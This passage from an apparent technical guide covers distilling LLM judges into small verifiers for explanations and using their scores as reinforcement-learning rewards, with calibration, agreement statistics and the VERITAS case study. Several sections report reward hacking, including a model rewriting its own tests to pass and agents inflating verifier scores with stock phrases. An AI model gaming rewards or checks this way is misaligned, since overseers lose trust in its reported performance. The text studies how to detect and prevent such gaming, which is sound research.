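The judge is needed because a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, tested this on StrategyQA with Llama-2 7B, a weak model by current standards. It got the right answer in 59% of its solutions, but GPT-4 found valid reasoning in only 19% of those correct solutions. On yes-or-no questions, a model is often right by luck. If every correct answer counted as good reasoning, about four out of five of the verifier's positive examples would contain bad reasoning.

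The study then compared verifiers trained on equally large datasets with different positive examples. Each verifier chose from five solutions, of which one was sound, two reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and two were wrong. Training on reasoning that GPT-4 had approved made the verifier significantly better at finding the sound solution than training on correct answers alone. As the researchers mixed in more approved reasoning, the verifier picked the sound solution more often but picked a correct answer about as often as before, so measuring only answer accuracy would have missed the improvement.

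The shortcut fails completely with a target label. The explainer is given the right answer, so a label based on the answer would accept the stick explanation, the restatement and the bench explanation.

Kawabata and Sugawara proposed a method called REPS to find better positive examples without a larger judge. For each question, Llama-2 took eight of its own solutions with correct answers and ran a knockout tournament. It compared each pair five times, alternating the order, and the majority winner went through to the next round. Verifiers trained on the winners picked the sound solution more often than verifiers trained on correct answers:

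| Dataset | Trained on correct answers | Trained on REPS winners |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 38.9% | 53.1% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.0% | 40.9% |
| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 39.0% |

Increasing the number of candidates up to 64 and the number of comparisons up to 20 then made the verifiers less accurate and the winning rationales longer. A judge's preference for longer rationales can produce this result. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good rationales 60% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, a majority of five picks the longer one 68% of the time, and a majority of 21 picks it 83% of the time. Each further round of the tournament applies the preference again. Repetition makes the judge more consistent, including in its bias, so it is worth checking whether accepted explanations are longer than rejected ones before training on the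 labels.

### Hard labels, soft labels and margins

A hard label is the judge's accept or reject, written as y = 1 or y = 0. The verifier outputs a probability p that the explanation is good, and training minimises the cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the judge rejected the bench explanation, the loss is 0.22 when the verifier gives it 0.2 and 2.30 when the verifier gives it 0.9, so the loss is much larger when the verifier is confidently wrong.

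A soft label replaces y with the judge's probability q of accepting the restatement, which the developer can read from the probabilities of the judge's verdict tokens or estimate by running the judge several times. If the judge accepts the restatement in six runs out of ten, q is 0.6, and the loss is lowest when p is also 0.6. A hard label from a single run would treat that verdict as certain. With enough similar examples, the verifier would still learn a value near 0.6 from hard labels, so soft labels help most when there are few examples and the judge's verdict varies between runs.

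Soft labels also pass on the judge's mistaken confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) turned a large model's scores and stated confidence into soft labels for BERT, a small text classifier. BERT's probabilities were better calibrated than the large model's stated confidence, which the paper attributes to averaging over noisy labels. But averaging would not remove overconfidence that is the same across all the labels.

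Hard labels can produce a verifier whose ratings reflect uncertainty. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) uses right-or-wrong labels to train a verifier that rates answers from 0 to 10. Because the reward is based on cross-entropy, a middling rating is the best choice when an answer seems as likely to be right as wrong.

If the judge gives numerical scores, the verifier can learn how far apart two explanations are. The usual loss for pairs, named after Bradley and Terry, depends only on which one the judge preferred:

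loss = −ln σ(r_good − r_bad)

Here r is the verifier's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. RM-Distiller instead penalises the squared difference between the verifier's score gap and the judge's. If the judge gives the stick explanation 9 and the bench explanation 3, the verifier's scores should also differ by 6 points, while a slightly clumsier version of the stick explanation should score only about a point below the original. This change raised the RewardBench average from 70.3% to 72.7% with GPT-4o as the teacher, and from 71.8% to 75.7% with Qwen3-14B.

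The full RM-Distiller recipe also produced a reward model that worked better in training. A Llama-3-8B model trained with it scored 20.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test, compared with 17.9% for the same training with an ordinary distilled reward model. But GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

### A score, a verdict or a written judgment

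The verifier can give its score in three ways, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared on maths and word puzzles in *Generative Verifiers*. In the first, a small extra output layer, called a classifier head, produces the score directly as a probability. In the second, the verifier answers a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and its score is the probability of the word "Yes". In the third, it writes out its reasoning before answering.

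The second method takes about as much compute as the first, since both need one pass over the text. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also used a verdict's probability as the reward, without training the verifier on written reasoning. Training a head can erode the model's knowledge of language. RM-Distiller counters this by continuing to train the student to predict the teacher's text, which added another 2.7 points on RewardBench with GPT-4o as the teacher.

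Written reasoning can catch errors that the other two methods miss. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a solution overlooks the word "each" and counts two streaming services at the price of one. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the reasoning verifier gave it 0.0015. When the reasoning verifier chose among solutions to grade-school maths problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. However, it averaged 32 written judgments per solution, and generating that many would use up much of the compute saved by distillation.

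For simpler checks, reasoning may add little. Chen and colleagues found that letting GPT-4o reason before it compared answers raised its accuracy from 96.4% to just under 97% on familiar datasets and lowered it slightly on unfamiliar ones. The cost of grading the test set rose from $13.09 to $20.15. Checking an explanation means comparing each claim with a one-sentence premise, which probably takes more reasoning than comparing answers but less than redoing a maths problem.

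A small verifier can learn to reason by imitating the judge. Search-Gen-V first learned to reproduce Gemini's short reasoning and labels. Reinforcement learning followed, with 70% of the reward for matching the labels, 20% for including reasoning in the right format and 10% for the output format. Its average F1 against Gemini's labels rose from 0.58 for the untrained model to 0.70 after imitation and 0.72 after reinforcement learning, close to Qwen3-235B's 0.74. On long research reports, it reached 0.57, up from 0.42. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the reasoning from that of the labels. Ma and colleagues had not yet used the verifier to train another model.

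A verifier can match the judge's verdicts without reasoning well. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) warns that a verifier rewarded only for its verdicts can do well by guessing or by following surface patterns. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with their training data. They kept a model's written judgment only if its verdict was correct, but with two possible verdicts a guess is correct half the time, and many of the judgments they kept were poor. Giving the model a reference solution while it wrote the judgments improved them.

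For short explanations, I would start with a one-pass verdict and add reasoning only if it catches clearly more invented details on held-out cases.

### Calibrating the score

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the explanations it scores at 0.8 are good. Raw scores can be poorly calibrated. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a widely used type of reward model on answers of which 47% were correct, and the model's scores, read as probabilities, averaged 0.90.

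They corrected their own verifier with Platt scaling, which needs only two fitted numbers, a and b:

calibrated score = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

A verifier trained on balanced data needs this correction. Suppose half of its training explanations were good, but only 10% of the explainer's are. The odds of a good explanation were 1 to 1 in the training data and are 1 to 9 in use, so we should divide the odds implied by each score by 9. That corresponds to a = 1 and b = −ln 9 ≈ −2.2, and it changes a score of 0.90 to 0.50.

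The developer fits a and b on a set of labelled explanations that were not used to train the verifier. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 labels for their training runs and found that about 100 were enough in their other tests. If the labels come from the judge, the calibrated score estimates how often the judge would accept the explanation. The developer needs human labels to estimate how often people would accept it.

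Two common measures of calibration are expected calibration error and the Brier score. Expected calibration error sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between the mean score and the actual success rate in each. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². Expected calibration error can mislead. A verifier that gives every answer in the 47% example a score of 0.47 has no calibration error, even though it can't tell good answers from bad. Its Brier score is 0.25, about the same as if it scored every answer 0.5.

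Calibration can also fail when the mix of texts changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a model on maths problems so hard that only 17% of its answers were right, but the verifier's average score was 0.28. They suggest refitting the calibration on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. Their verifier is a 26-billion-parameter model that grades maths answers, so a small verifier for explanations may well need more labels or more frequent refitting.

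Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the explanations as long as a is positive, so it can't fix a verifier that ranks the bench explanation above the stick explanation.

### Testing agreement

The test set should contain pairs left out of training, since different explanations of the same pair share most of their content. It should also contain unfamiliar kinds of data. Chen and colleagues held out seven datasets and four models for this purpose. Their smallest verifier, with half a billion parameters, scored 96.9% on familiar datasets and 95.5% on unfamiliar ones, close to GPT-4o's 96.4% and 96.2%.

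Those scores depended heavily on how hard the cases were. On the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built largely from disputed cases, the same small verifier scored 79.8% and the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier scored 87.5%. Liu and colleagues also made CompassVerifier, which may have given it an advantage. But it led on the hard part of another team's benchmark too, with 88.1% against 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter xVerify. None of these figures measures how reliable xVerify remains when a model is training against it.

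Raw agreement can be high even if the verifier has learned nothing. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of explanations. A verifier that accepts everything agrees with it 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the product of the two acceptance rates plus the product of the two rejection rates. Here that gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ = 0. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1. If the verifier also accepts 90% of explanations and agrees with the judge on 90%, p_e is 0.82 and κ is 0.44. If both accept half, the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.80. *Beyond Correctness* reports 89.9% agreement for its verifier, so that figure is hard to interpret without the judge's acceptance rate.

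The developer should compare both the judge and the verifier with people in the same way. Kawabata and Sugawara labelled 100 rationales themselves and found a κ of 0.62 between their labels and GPT-4's, which many researchers would consider good enough. For each of their three datasets, they also examined 100 rationales that GPT-4 had rejected and found no errors in 3 to 10 of them. This measures how often a rejection was wrong, but wrong acceptances are the greater concern in training because the explainer gets rewarded for them.

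False positives matter more when fewer of the explanations are good. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 explanations are good, and the verifier accepts 95 of them. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also accepts 90 of the 900 bad ones, so only 95 of the 185 accepted explanations, about 51%, are good. Yet this verifier judges 90.5% of all the explanations correctly, and its κ is 0.62, the same as GPT-4's in the REPS study.

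If half of the explanations were good, 90% of those the same verifier accepted would be good. The developer should therefore estimate the share of good explanations from the explainer's actual output, since a balanced test set makes the verifier look much safer than it is. In the original example, accepting all 100 good explanations would raise the share of accepted explanations that are good only from 51% to 53%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 91%. Even a verifier that makes no mistakes has to reject about 300 bad explanations before the developer can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%.

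## Turning verifier scores into training updates

Once a verifier has passed its tests, its scores serve as the reward for training the explainer. Much recent work does this training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on maths problems.

### One training step

The explainer receives the stick pair with its target label and writes several explanations, say eight. The verifier scores each of them. The algorithm then works out each explanation's advantage, which is how its score r compares with the rest of the group:

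advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of every token in an explanation if the explanation's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Later steps sample from the updated explainer.

Clipping limits how much one batch can change the explainer. Suppose the limit is 20%, and the explainer gave the word "hand" a probability of 0.30 when it wrote the stick explanation. Once the update has raised that to 0.36, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. The next batch's limit is measured from the new probability, so clipping slows a drift towards bad explanations but can't prevent one.

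GRPO is a simpler version of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra component, the critic, to predict the reward, and bases the advantage on how far the actual reward is above or below that prediction. GRPO uses the group's mean reward in place of the prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves the memory a critic would need, but that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Because every sample has to be scored, a verifier that takes little compute is more valuable.

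### A group of eight

When the verifier only accepts or rejects, the advantages depend on nothing but the share p of the group that it accepted. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that an accepted response gets √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of eight, that gives:

| Accepted | Advantage of each accepted explanation | Advantage of each rejected explanation |
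|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. Software that divides by seven gives a lone accepted explanation an advantage of 2.47 instead of 2.65. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and reward diversity among the factors that affect GRPO's signal.

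When the verifier accepts only one explanation in a group, that explanation gets 4.6 times the advantage that each accepted explanation would get if there were six. This is useful when the acceptance is right, because the explainer should repeat a rare success on a hard pair. But if the one accepted explanation is the bench explanation, the verifier's mistake gives it the largest advantage possible in the group. A sound explanation that the verifier rejected in the same group gets an advantage of −0.38.

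Groups like this can be common. Suppose all eight explanations of a hard pair are bad and the verifier's false-positive rate is 10%. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 57%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance is still 8%. Every acceptance in such a group is false, so a verifier's errors are most harmful on pairs the explainer can't yet explain.

Switching to PPO wouldn't remove the problem. Even with a critic that predicted the acceptance rates perfectly, the lone acceptance would have an advantage of 0.875 and each of six acceptances would have an advantage of 0.25, which is still a ratio of 3.5.

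### Graded or binary scores

With graded scores, the explainer can learn from a group in which every explanation is acceptable, because some still score higher than others. But GRPO magnifies small differences in score. If seven explanations score 0.91 and one scores 0.92, that one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the verifier had accepted it and rejected the others. A difference of 0.01 could easily be noise in a small verifier. Rounding the scores to a few levels would remove many such differences.

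Another option is not to divide by the standard deviation, which would reduce that 2.65 to about 0.009. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GDPO* on a task where a model calls software tools and earns separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as it did with their own method, but it never learned the format. This problem might not arise with a single verifier score.

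*Crossing the Reward Bridge* compared binary and graded rewards using a 7-billion-parameter verifier, distilled from 160,000 verdicts by a 72-billion-parameter judge. The verifier compared answers with reference answers, and the graded reward was the probability of its verdict. On maths, the two kinds of reward gave results within a point of each other. On college questions from many subjects, the outcome depended on the training algorithm:

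| Algorithm | Accuracy with binary rewards | Accuracy with graded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1% | 29.0% |

The study also tested whether distillation was worthwhile. With binary rewards on maths, training against the large judge reached 62.7%, against the distilled verifier 62.5%, and against an undistilled 7-billion-parameter model only 58.8%. The judge also marked the test answers, so errors that it shared with the verifier could go unnoticed, although the judge agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa above 0.86).

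One practical advantage of a binary score for explanations is that the developer can raise the acceptance threshold until few bad explanations pass, though this also rejects some good ones.

### Rewarding unlabelled data with one token

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, did without a distilled verifier and took a graded reward directly from a fairly small judge. The student model had 125 million parameters and wrote short Python programs to solve school maths problems. The judge, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether each program was correct, answering only "Yes" or "No". With their settings, the reward was:

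reward = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), or 0 if that is below 0.35

The student learns from a stronger model's scores of the student's attempts, rather than by copying the stronger model's text as in ordinary distillation. The stronger model needs to produce only one token. Scoring a sample of solutions to 200 problems this way took 49 seconds, compared with 152 seconds using a rubric. It also ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one in 88% of cases, compared with 74.5% using the rubric.

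These are the student's results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Source of reward | Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 7,356 labelled | 30.5% |
| Judge | The same questions, without answers | 29.2% |
| Judge | 385,461 unlabelled | 33.1% |
| Correct answers and judge | Both sets | 35.1% |
| Answers generated by GPT-4 | The larger set | 36.0% |

On the same questions, rewarding the model with the judge worked slightly worse than rewarding it with the correct answers. The judge did better on the larger set because it also worked on questions without reliable answers. Even there, GPT-4's answers worked better than the judge alone. Combining the judge with a reranker, a model trained to pick the best of several solutions, gave 40.7% accuracy. These runs used PPO. When the reward combined correct answers with the judge, switching to GRPO raised accuracy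 from 35.1% to 37.3%.

Training without correct answers was also less stable. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, one of two students collapsed when the only reward came from the judge, and both collapsed when it came from the reranker. In one example, the student wrote no code after the function's opening lines, and the judge scored this higher than an incorrect but reasonable program. Adding correct answers for part of the data prevented the collapse. An explainer that already receives the target label has no comparable safeguard.

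### Adding or multiplying rewards

If the explainer also predicts the label, the developer can reward both accuracy and the verifier's score. Multiplying the two, rather than adding them, avoids rewarding a convincing explanation of a wrong label.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that added several rewards together. The total kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was earning points for desirable behaviour without getting more answers right. Changing the reward weights shifted the problem without solving it, so the paper proposes awarding those points only when the answer is correct.

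*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) tested this kind of gate on maths problems. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.7 to 1 for a correct one, depending on a judge's rating of the reasoning. The model scored 45.7% with this gate, 41.3% when wrong answers could earn some reward, and 39.1% when the answer and reasoning scores were simply added. The test set has only about 46 problems, so the gate's advantage is two or three problems. The judge's ratings are more useful evidence. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong answers got at least 3 out of 5 for their reasoning, so a judge of reasoning can't replace a check of the answer.

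Multiplying scores matters most when one score is easy to game and the other detects the gaming. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combined automatic tests with a second model that learned to tell demonstrations from the trained model's output. Adding and multiplying the two scores worked about equally well on ordinary bug fixing, but multiplying worked much better on an arithmetic task where the model could rewrite its own tests. Once the second model recognised a cheating solution, the product fell to nearly zero, whereas the sum still rewarded the passed tests.

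Giving the harder objective a larger weight often doesn't stop a model from favouring the easier one. In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues rewarded maths answers for being correct and for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy initially dropped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

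Adding scores before GRPO compares them also loses information. Suppose the verifier scores groundedness and reason-giving separately. The stick explanation passes both tests, the bench explanation passes only the reason-giving test, and a sentence about penguins passes neither. In a group of two, the stick explanation gets an advantage of 1 whether it is paired with the bench explanation or the penguin sentence. *GDPO* calculates an advantage for each score separately and then adds them, which gives the stick explanation 1 against the bench explanation and 2 against the penguin sentence. Over five runs of the tool-calling task, GDPO raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

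Multiplication has a drawback too, because it makes success rarer. If a quarter of the explanations pass each test independently, only one in sixteen passes both. About 60% of groups of eight would then contain no success and provide no training signal, compared with 10% for either test alone. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies its scores for the decision to reason, the quality of the reasoning and the answer, but adds a separate format reward, so a well-formed response still receives some reward.

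The right gate depends on which label the explainer has to explain. If the developer supplies the correct label, every explanation passes a gate on accuracy, so the gate has to be on groundedness instead. The bench explanation then gets no reward for being clear. If the explainer has to explain its own prediction, a gate on accuracy means that good explanations of wrong predictions get no reward, though a developer may want them just as much as good explanations of correct ones.

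### Rewarding parts of the output separately

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the explainer writes the correct label followed by the bench explanation and the total reward is low, the update lowers the probability of the correct label as well as the invented bench.

Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, gave different parts of the output different advantages. Their model decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It copies out the text, marks telling passages, labels each as human or AI, explains why, and gives each explanation a score. A large judge, Grok-4.1-Fast, rates how credible each explanation is, and the training uses that rating c as follows:

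| Part of the output | What it earns |
|---|---|
| Copied text | An advantage of zero |
| Formatting marks | A small, fixed positive advantage |
| Human or AI label | A reward of c if the label is right, and a different formula if it is wrong |
| Explanation | A reward of c times a check on length and repetition |
| Score | A reward of 1 minus the gap between the model's score and c |

Each of the last three has its own comparison group, so a response can gain on its labels and lose on its explanations. According to the paper, wrong labels with weak explanations receive the heaviest penalty, but the printed formula for wrong labels, 1 − c, gives them the highest reward. The formula should be checked before reuse.

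Creo and Ranganath report that using one advantage for all tokens led the model to stop following the required format. After training, the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates human from AI text, was 0.927, up from 0.638 after supervised training. Five language models preferred its explanations to human experts' comments in 72.3% of comparisons. No human judges took part, and the model's explanations were about a quarter longer, which may have made the judges more likely to prefer them.

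### Format and length

A format reward can cause more trouble than it prevents. Creo and Ranganath first gave a reward of 0 to any response in the wrong format, and training collapsed. The error was often as small as a missing comma, but the penalty applied to every token in the response. They switched to repairing small format errors before the update. A format reward may be unnecessary when the verifier reads free text, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* didn't use one.

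Minimum length rules can fail in a similar way. Shen and colleagues tried to prevent empty programs by giving a judge reward of 0 to any program under four lines. In some runs the student then received no reward and collapsed, and in runs where the student hadn't been cheating, the rule lowered performance.

GRPO can also favour longer text even when no reward depends on length. The original version averages the update over the tokens of each response, so a long bad explanation is discouraged less per token than a short one. For example, a rejected explanation with an advantage of −0.38 gets −0.038 per token if it has ten tokens, but only about −0.01 if it has forty. *OR Else* mentions a corrected version of GRPO that addresses a bias towards longer responses.

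### The KL penalty

Many training recipes also penalise the explainer for moving away from its starting point. With PPO, the developer usually subtracts the penalty from the reward:

reward − β ln(current probability / starting probability)

*DeepSeekMath* instead adds the KL distance to the training loss, with a weight β of 0.04. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* subtracts the penalty from the reward, with a β of 0.01. If an explanation becomes 100 times as probable as it was at the start of training, this penalty is only 0.046. A typical normalised reward is about 1, so the penalty mainly restrains large changes.

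Mroueh analyses the penalty's effect in an idealised case with accept/reject rewards. Training raises the acceptance rate above the starting model's, but it multiplies the probability of every accepted response to the same input by the same factor, so the accepted responses keep their relative frequencies. In the earlier example of a verifier with a 10% false-positive rate, 10% of all the explanations were good, compared with 51% of those the verifier accepted. If those rates hold for each pair, an explainer trained until the verifier accepts nearly everything would write good explanations about 51% of the time.

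That is a large improvement on 10%, but roughly the best result possible with this verifier under these assumptions. Without the penalty, nothing fixes the proportions, and the explainer may drift towards whichever accepted explanations are easiest to write. Real training only approximates this theory, and Damani and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not stop the cheating in the task with rewritable tests.

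### Using the same scores with less pressure

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use the verifier without letting the explainer adapt to it continuously. The explainer writes n explanations, and the developer keeps the one the verifier scores highest, without updating the explainer. With the verifier above, writing eight explanations instead of one raises the chance of getting an accepted one from 18.5% to about 81%. The accepted explanation is still good only 51% of the time, but a false acceptance affects only that output. The drawback is that every user request requires generating eight explanations.

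Filtering moves that work into training. The developer samples explanations from the starting model, keeps the accepted ones and fine-tunes the explainer on them. Every accepted explanation counts equally, so a rare false acceptance gets no extra weight. Because the collection is fixed, the developer can have the large judge recheck the accepted explanations before training. If the collection is small, the developer may not need a distilled verifier at all. Repeating the process with the same verifier brings much less improvement, because most of the remaining bad explanations are ones the verifier has already accepted.

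Preference training uses pairs, such as the stick explanation over the bench explanation. The common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), minimises:

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(good) / π₀(good)) − ln(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

Here π is the explainer's current probability for an explanation and π₀ is its starting probability. Unlike filtering, DPO also uses the rejected explanation. The developer can discard pairs with nearly equal scores, which keeps small verifier errors out of the training data. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two explanations, so it can fall even when the preferred explanation becomes less probable.

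The gentler methods may also achieve less. *DeepSeekMath* compared several of them on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two maths benchmarks. Early in training, filtering samples from the current model worked about as well as filtering samples from the starting model, but later it worked clearly better. GRPO did better still, which the paper attributes to its graded rewards and its penalties for poor responses. The reward model in those experiments was trained on checked maths answers. With a verifier that accepts bench explanations, the extra optimisation that helped in maths could just as easily produce more of them. It therefore makes sense to start with filtering and move to GRPO only if people prefer the results, not just if the verifier scores them higher.

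## Two complete projects, from judge to trained explainer

Two projects went all the way from a judge's ratings to a trained explainer. In the VERITAS project, described in *Beyond Correctness*, Xu and colleagues trained a search agent to reason from the documents it retrieves. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write explanations that let a reader work out a decision the model itself never sees. Their project is the clearest case of pushing explanations towards a target label.

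### VERITAS: the judge and the verifier

VERITAS builds on Search-R1, a question-answering agent that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The agent writes out its reasoning, queries a search engine and reads the returned documents, repeating these steps until it answers. Its training rewarded only answers that exactly matched the reference, so it could earn full reward while misusing the documents. In one example, the agent is asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returns a biography of the banker Walter Sachs, which names Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as his parents. The agent writes that the documents contain nothing about her husband, then answers "partner", which was Walter's position.

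Xu and colleagues wanted the reasoning after each search to be grounded in the documents the agent had just retrieved. They also wanted the final answer to appear in the reasoning just before it, which a simple text match can check. They measured whether each query followed from the reasoning, but left this out of training because Search-R1 already scored well on it.

Scoring groundedness required a judge, so the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 cases from Search-R1's output. They used 24,000 to train a verifier and 3,000 to test it. The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. It agreed with Claude on 89.9% of the test cases, with a kappa of 0.797. Together, these figures imply that Claude accepted about half of the test cases, so the verifier couldn't have scored well by accepting everything.

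When Claude labelled the test cases again, only 92.0% of its verdicts stayed the same, even with the temperature, which controls random variation, at zero. A verifier that always predicted the verdict Claude gave more often for each case would have scored between 92% and 96%, so this one was fairly close to the limit.

Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with Claude to that level from 75.3%. In a pilot with 6,000 training labels, the model reached 87.5% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 86.1%, so a developer short of compute could probably have used the smaller model. The verifier the team chose had twice as many parameters as the agent it would train, so it was cheap to run only in comparison with Claude.

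Xu and colleagues define grounded reasoning as a valid summary of the new documents or a valid deduction from them, but their prompt tells the judge to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the documents. The reasoning about Louisa Goldman considers the documents but gets them wrong. The paper lists it as ungrounded, yet a judge that took the prompt literally could accept it. The bench explanation might also pass, because it mentions the stick.

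### VERITAS: training the agent

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO on two sets of questions. In the paper's first version, from 2025, the reward was:

reward = 0.9 × correct answer + 0.05 × groundedness + 0.02 × answer found in the reasoning

A wrong answer with perfect reasoning earns at most 0.07, while a right answer with ungrounded reasoning still earns at least 0.9. The verifier therefore mostly separates attempts that are equally right or equally wrong. On questions the agent nearly always gets wrong, the verifier's score is often the main difference in reward between attempts.

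Performance fell when either of the two small weights went above 0.05. With the text-match weight at 0.05, the agent already overfitted the two training sets and did worse on other datasets.

The revised version, which Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, also trains the agent without the groundedness reward at first and adds it later. Across seven benchmarks, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% for Search-R1 to 44.7%. Measured groundedness rose from 0.608 to 0.697.

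The accuracy gain is small. Each benchmark has equal weight in the average, although Bamboogle has only 125 questions and another benchmark has more than 14,000. Fourteen more correct answers on Bamboogle would be enough to produce the whole gain. However, the team repeated the training with three random seeds, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The first version of the paper reported 43.7% for its best variant, while Search-R1 with only a format reward added scored 43.4%. It seems safe to conclude that the groundedness reward didn't harm accuracy, but the evidence that it helped is weaker.

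### Whether the reasoning became better grounded

The rise in measured groundedness is harder to interpret, because the verifier that measured it also supplied the reward. The higher score confirms that the optimisation worked, but the agent may or may not be using its documents better.

Xu and colleagues argue that they avoided this circularity by using a different judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which did not label any of the verifier's training data. But Claude 4.5 scored only other agents, in the part of the study before VERITAS. Neither the main results nor the appendices contain an independent score for the agent trained against the verifier.

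Comparing the verifier with Claude 4.5 on the other agents gives some reason for concern. On an agent trained differently from Search-R1, the two agreed on only 73.2% of cases (kappa 0.384). The verifier was also too generous, averaging 0.339 against Claude's 0.241. The change of judge probably explains little of this, because the two Claude models agreed on 91.5% of the original test cases. If both averages cover the same cases, the verifier accepted about a quarter of what Claude 4.5 rejected, and more than half of its acceptances were wrong by Claude's standard.

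The verifier's average for that agent was therefore 0.098 too high, which is more than the 0.089 gain from VERITAS training. Training against a verifier changes how the agent writes. If the verifier overscores the new text as much as it overscored the other agent's text, but does not overscore Search-R1's text, there may be no real gain.

A variant trained without the verifier also improved, from 0.608 to 0.652. Because its training didn't depend on the verifier's score, its gain is more likely to reflect a real change in the reasoning. But it also means the verifier's reward can account for only about half of the 0.089 gain.

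An independent check would need only about 450 cases from each agent, scored by Claude 4.5 or by people who didn't know which agent had written what. That would be enough to detect a difference between 0.608 and 0.697 about four times in five.

### What would establish reward hacking

Including the groundedness reward from the start of training led to what Xu and colleagues call reward hacking. Measured groundedness was higher than when they delayed the reward, but accuracy was only 43.3%, about the same as Search-R1's.

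The result fits that description, but it could also have a more innocent explanation. The verifier doesn't score accuracy, so an agent could reason more carefully from its documents and still answer no better if its searches didn't find the answer. The training curves lend this some support. With the reward in place from the start, the agent stayed closer to its starting point (a lower KL distance) and its choices became more predictable (a lower entropy). It may have settled early on a safe way of writing about whatever it found, and so explored fewer ways of searching. That would be a conflict between two goals, which could arise even if the verifier made no errors. But a low KL distance doesn't rule out hacking, since the agent may need to change very little to produce a stock phrase that raises the verifier's score.

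To establish reward hacking, the team would need to show that the verifier's score rose while true groundedness did not. The most direct test is to have people score outputs from several points in both training runs, without knowing which run each output came from. If the gap between the verifier's scores and the human scores grows faster in the run without the delay, the agent is exploiting the verifier's errors. If the human scores rise along with the verifier's, the delay is just a way of balancing accuracy against groundedness.

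Another useful check is whether the wrongly accepted outputs share a feature, such as opening with "Based on the search results". If adding that phrase to ungrounded reasoning makes the verifier accept it, the explainer can learn to exploit the error during training.

In the first version of the paper, which describes no delay, the verifier's groundedness score rose from 0.467 to 0.842 on the benchmarks that require combining several facts, while accuracy rose only from 36.1% to 37.9%. Such a large improvement in the use of evidence might be expected to produce more right answers, so the score may overstate the improvement, but without an outside judge this is only a suspicion.

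### Hiding the decision from the explainer

Yang and colleagues want an explanation that leads to a given decision, which may be a move by a game-playing agent or the answer to a multiple-choice question. The explainer sees the game or the question, but not the decision, and writes out its reasoning. It earns a high reward if a reader of the explanation would pick the true decision.

To discourage restatements, they hide the decision from the explainer, which then risks being wrong if it names a label. For the stick pair, the explainer would see the two sentences and the three possible labels, and would have to argue for "contradiction" without knowing that it was the target. The drawback is that the explainer now has to solve the problem as well as explain it, so a low score can mean either a bad explanation or a wrong guess.

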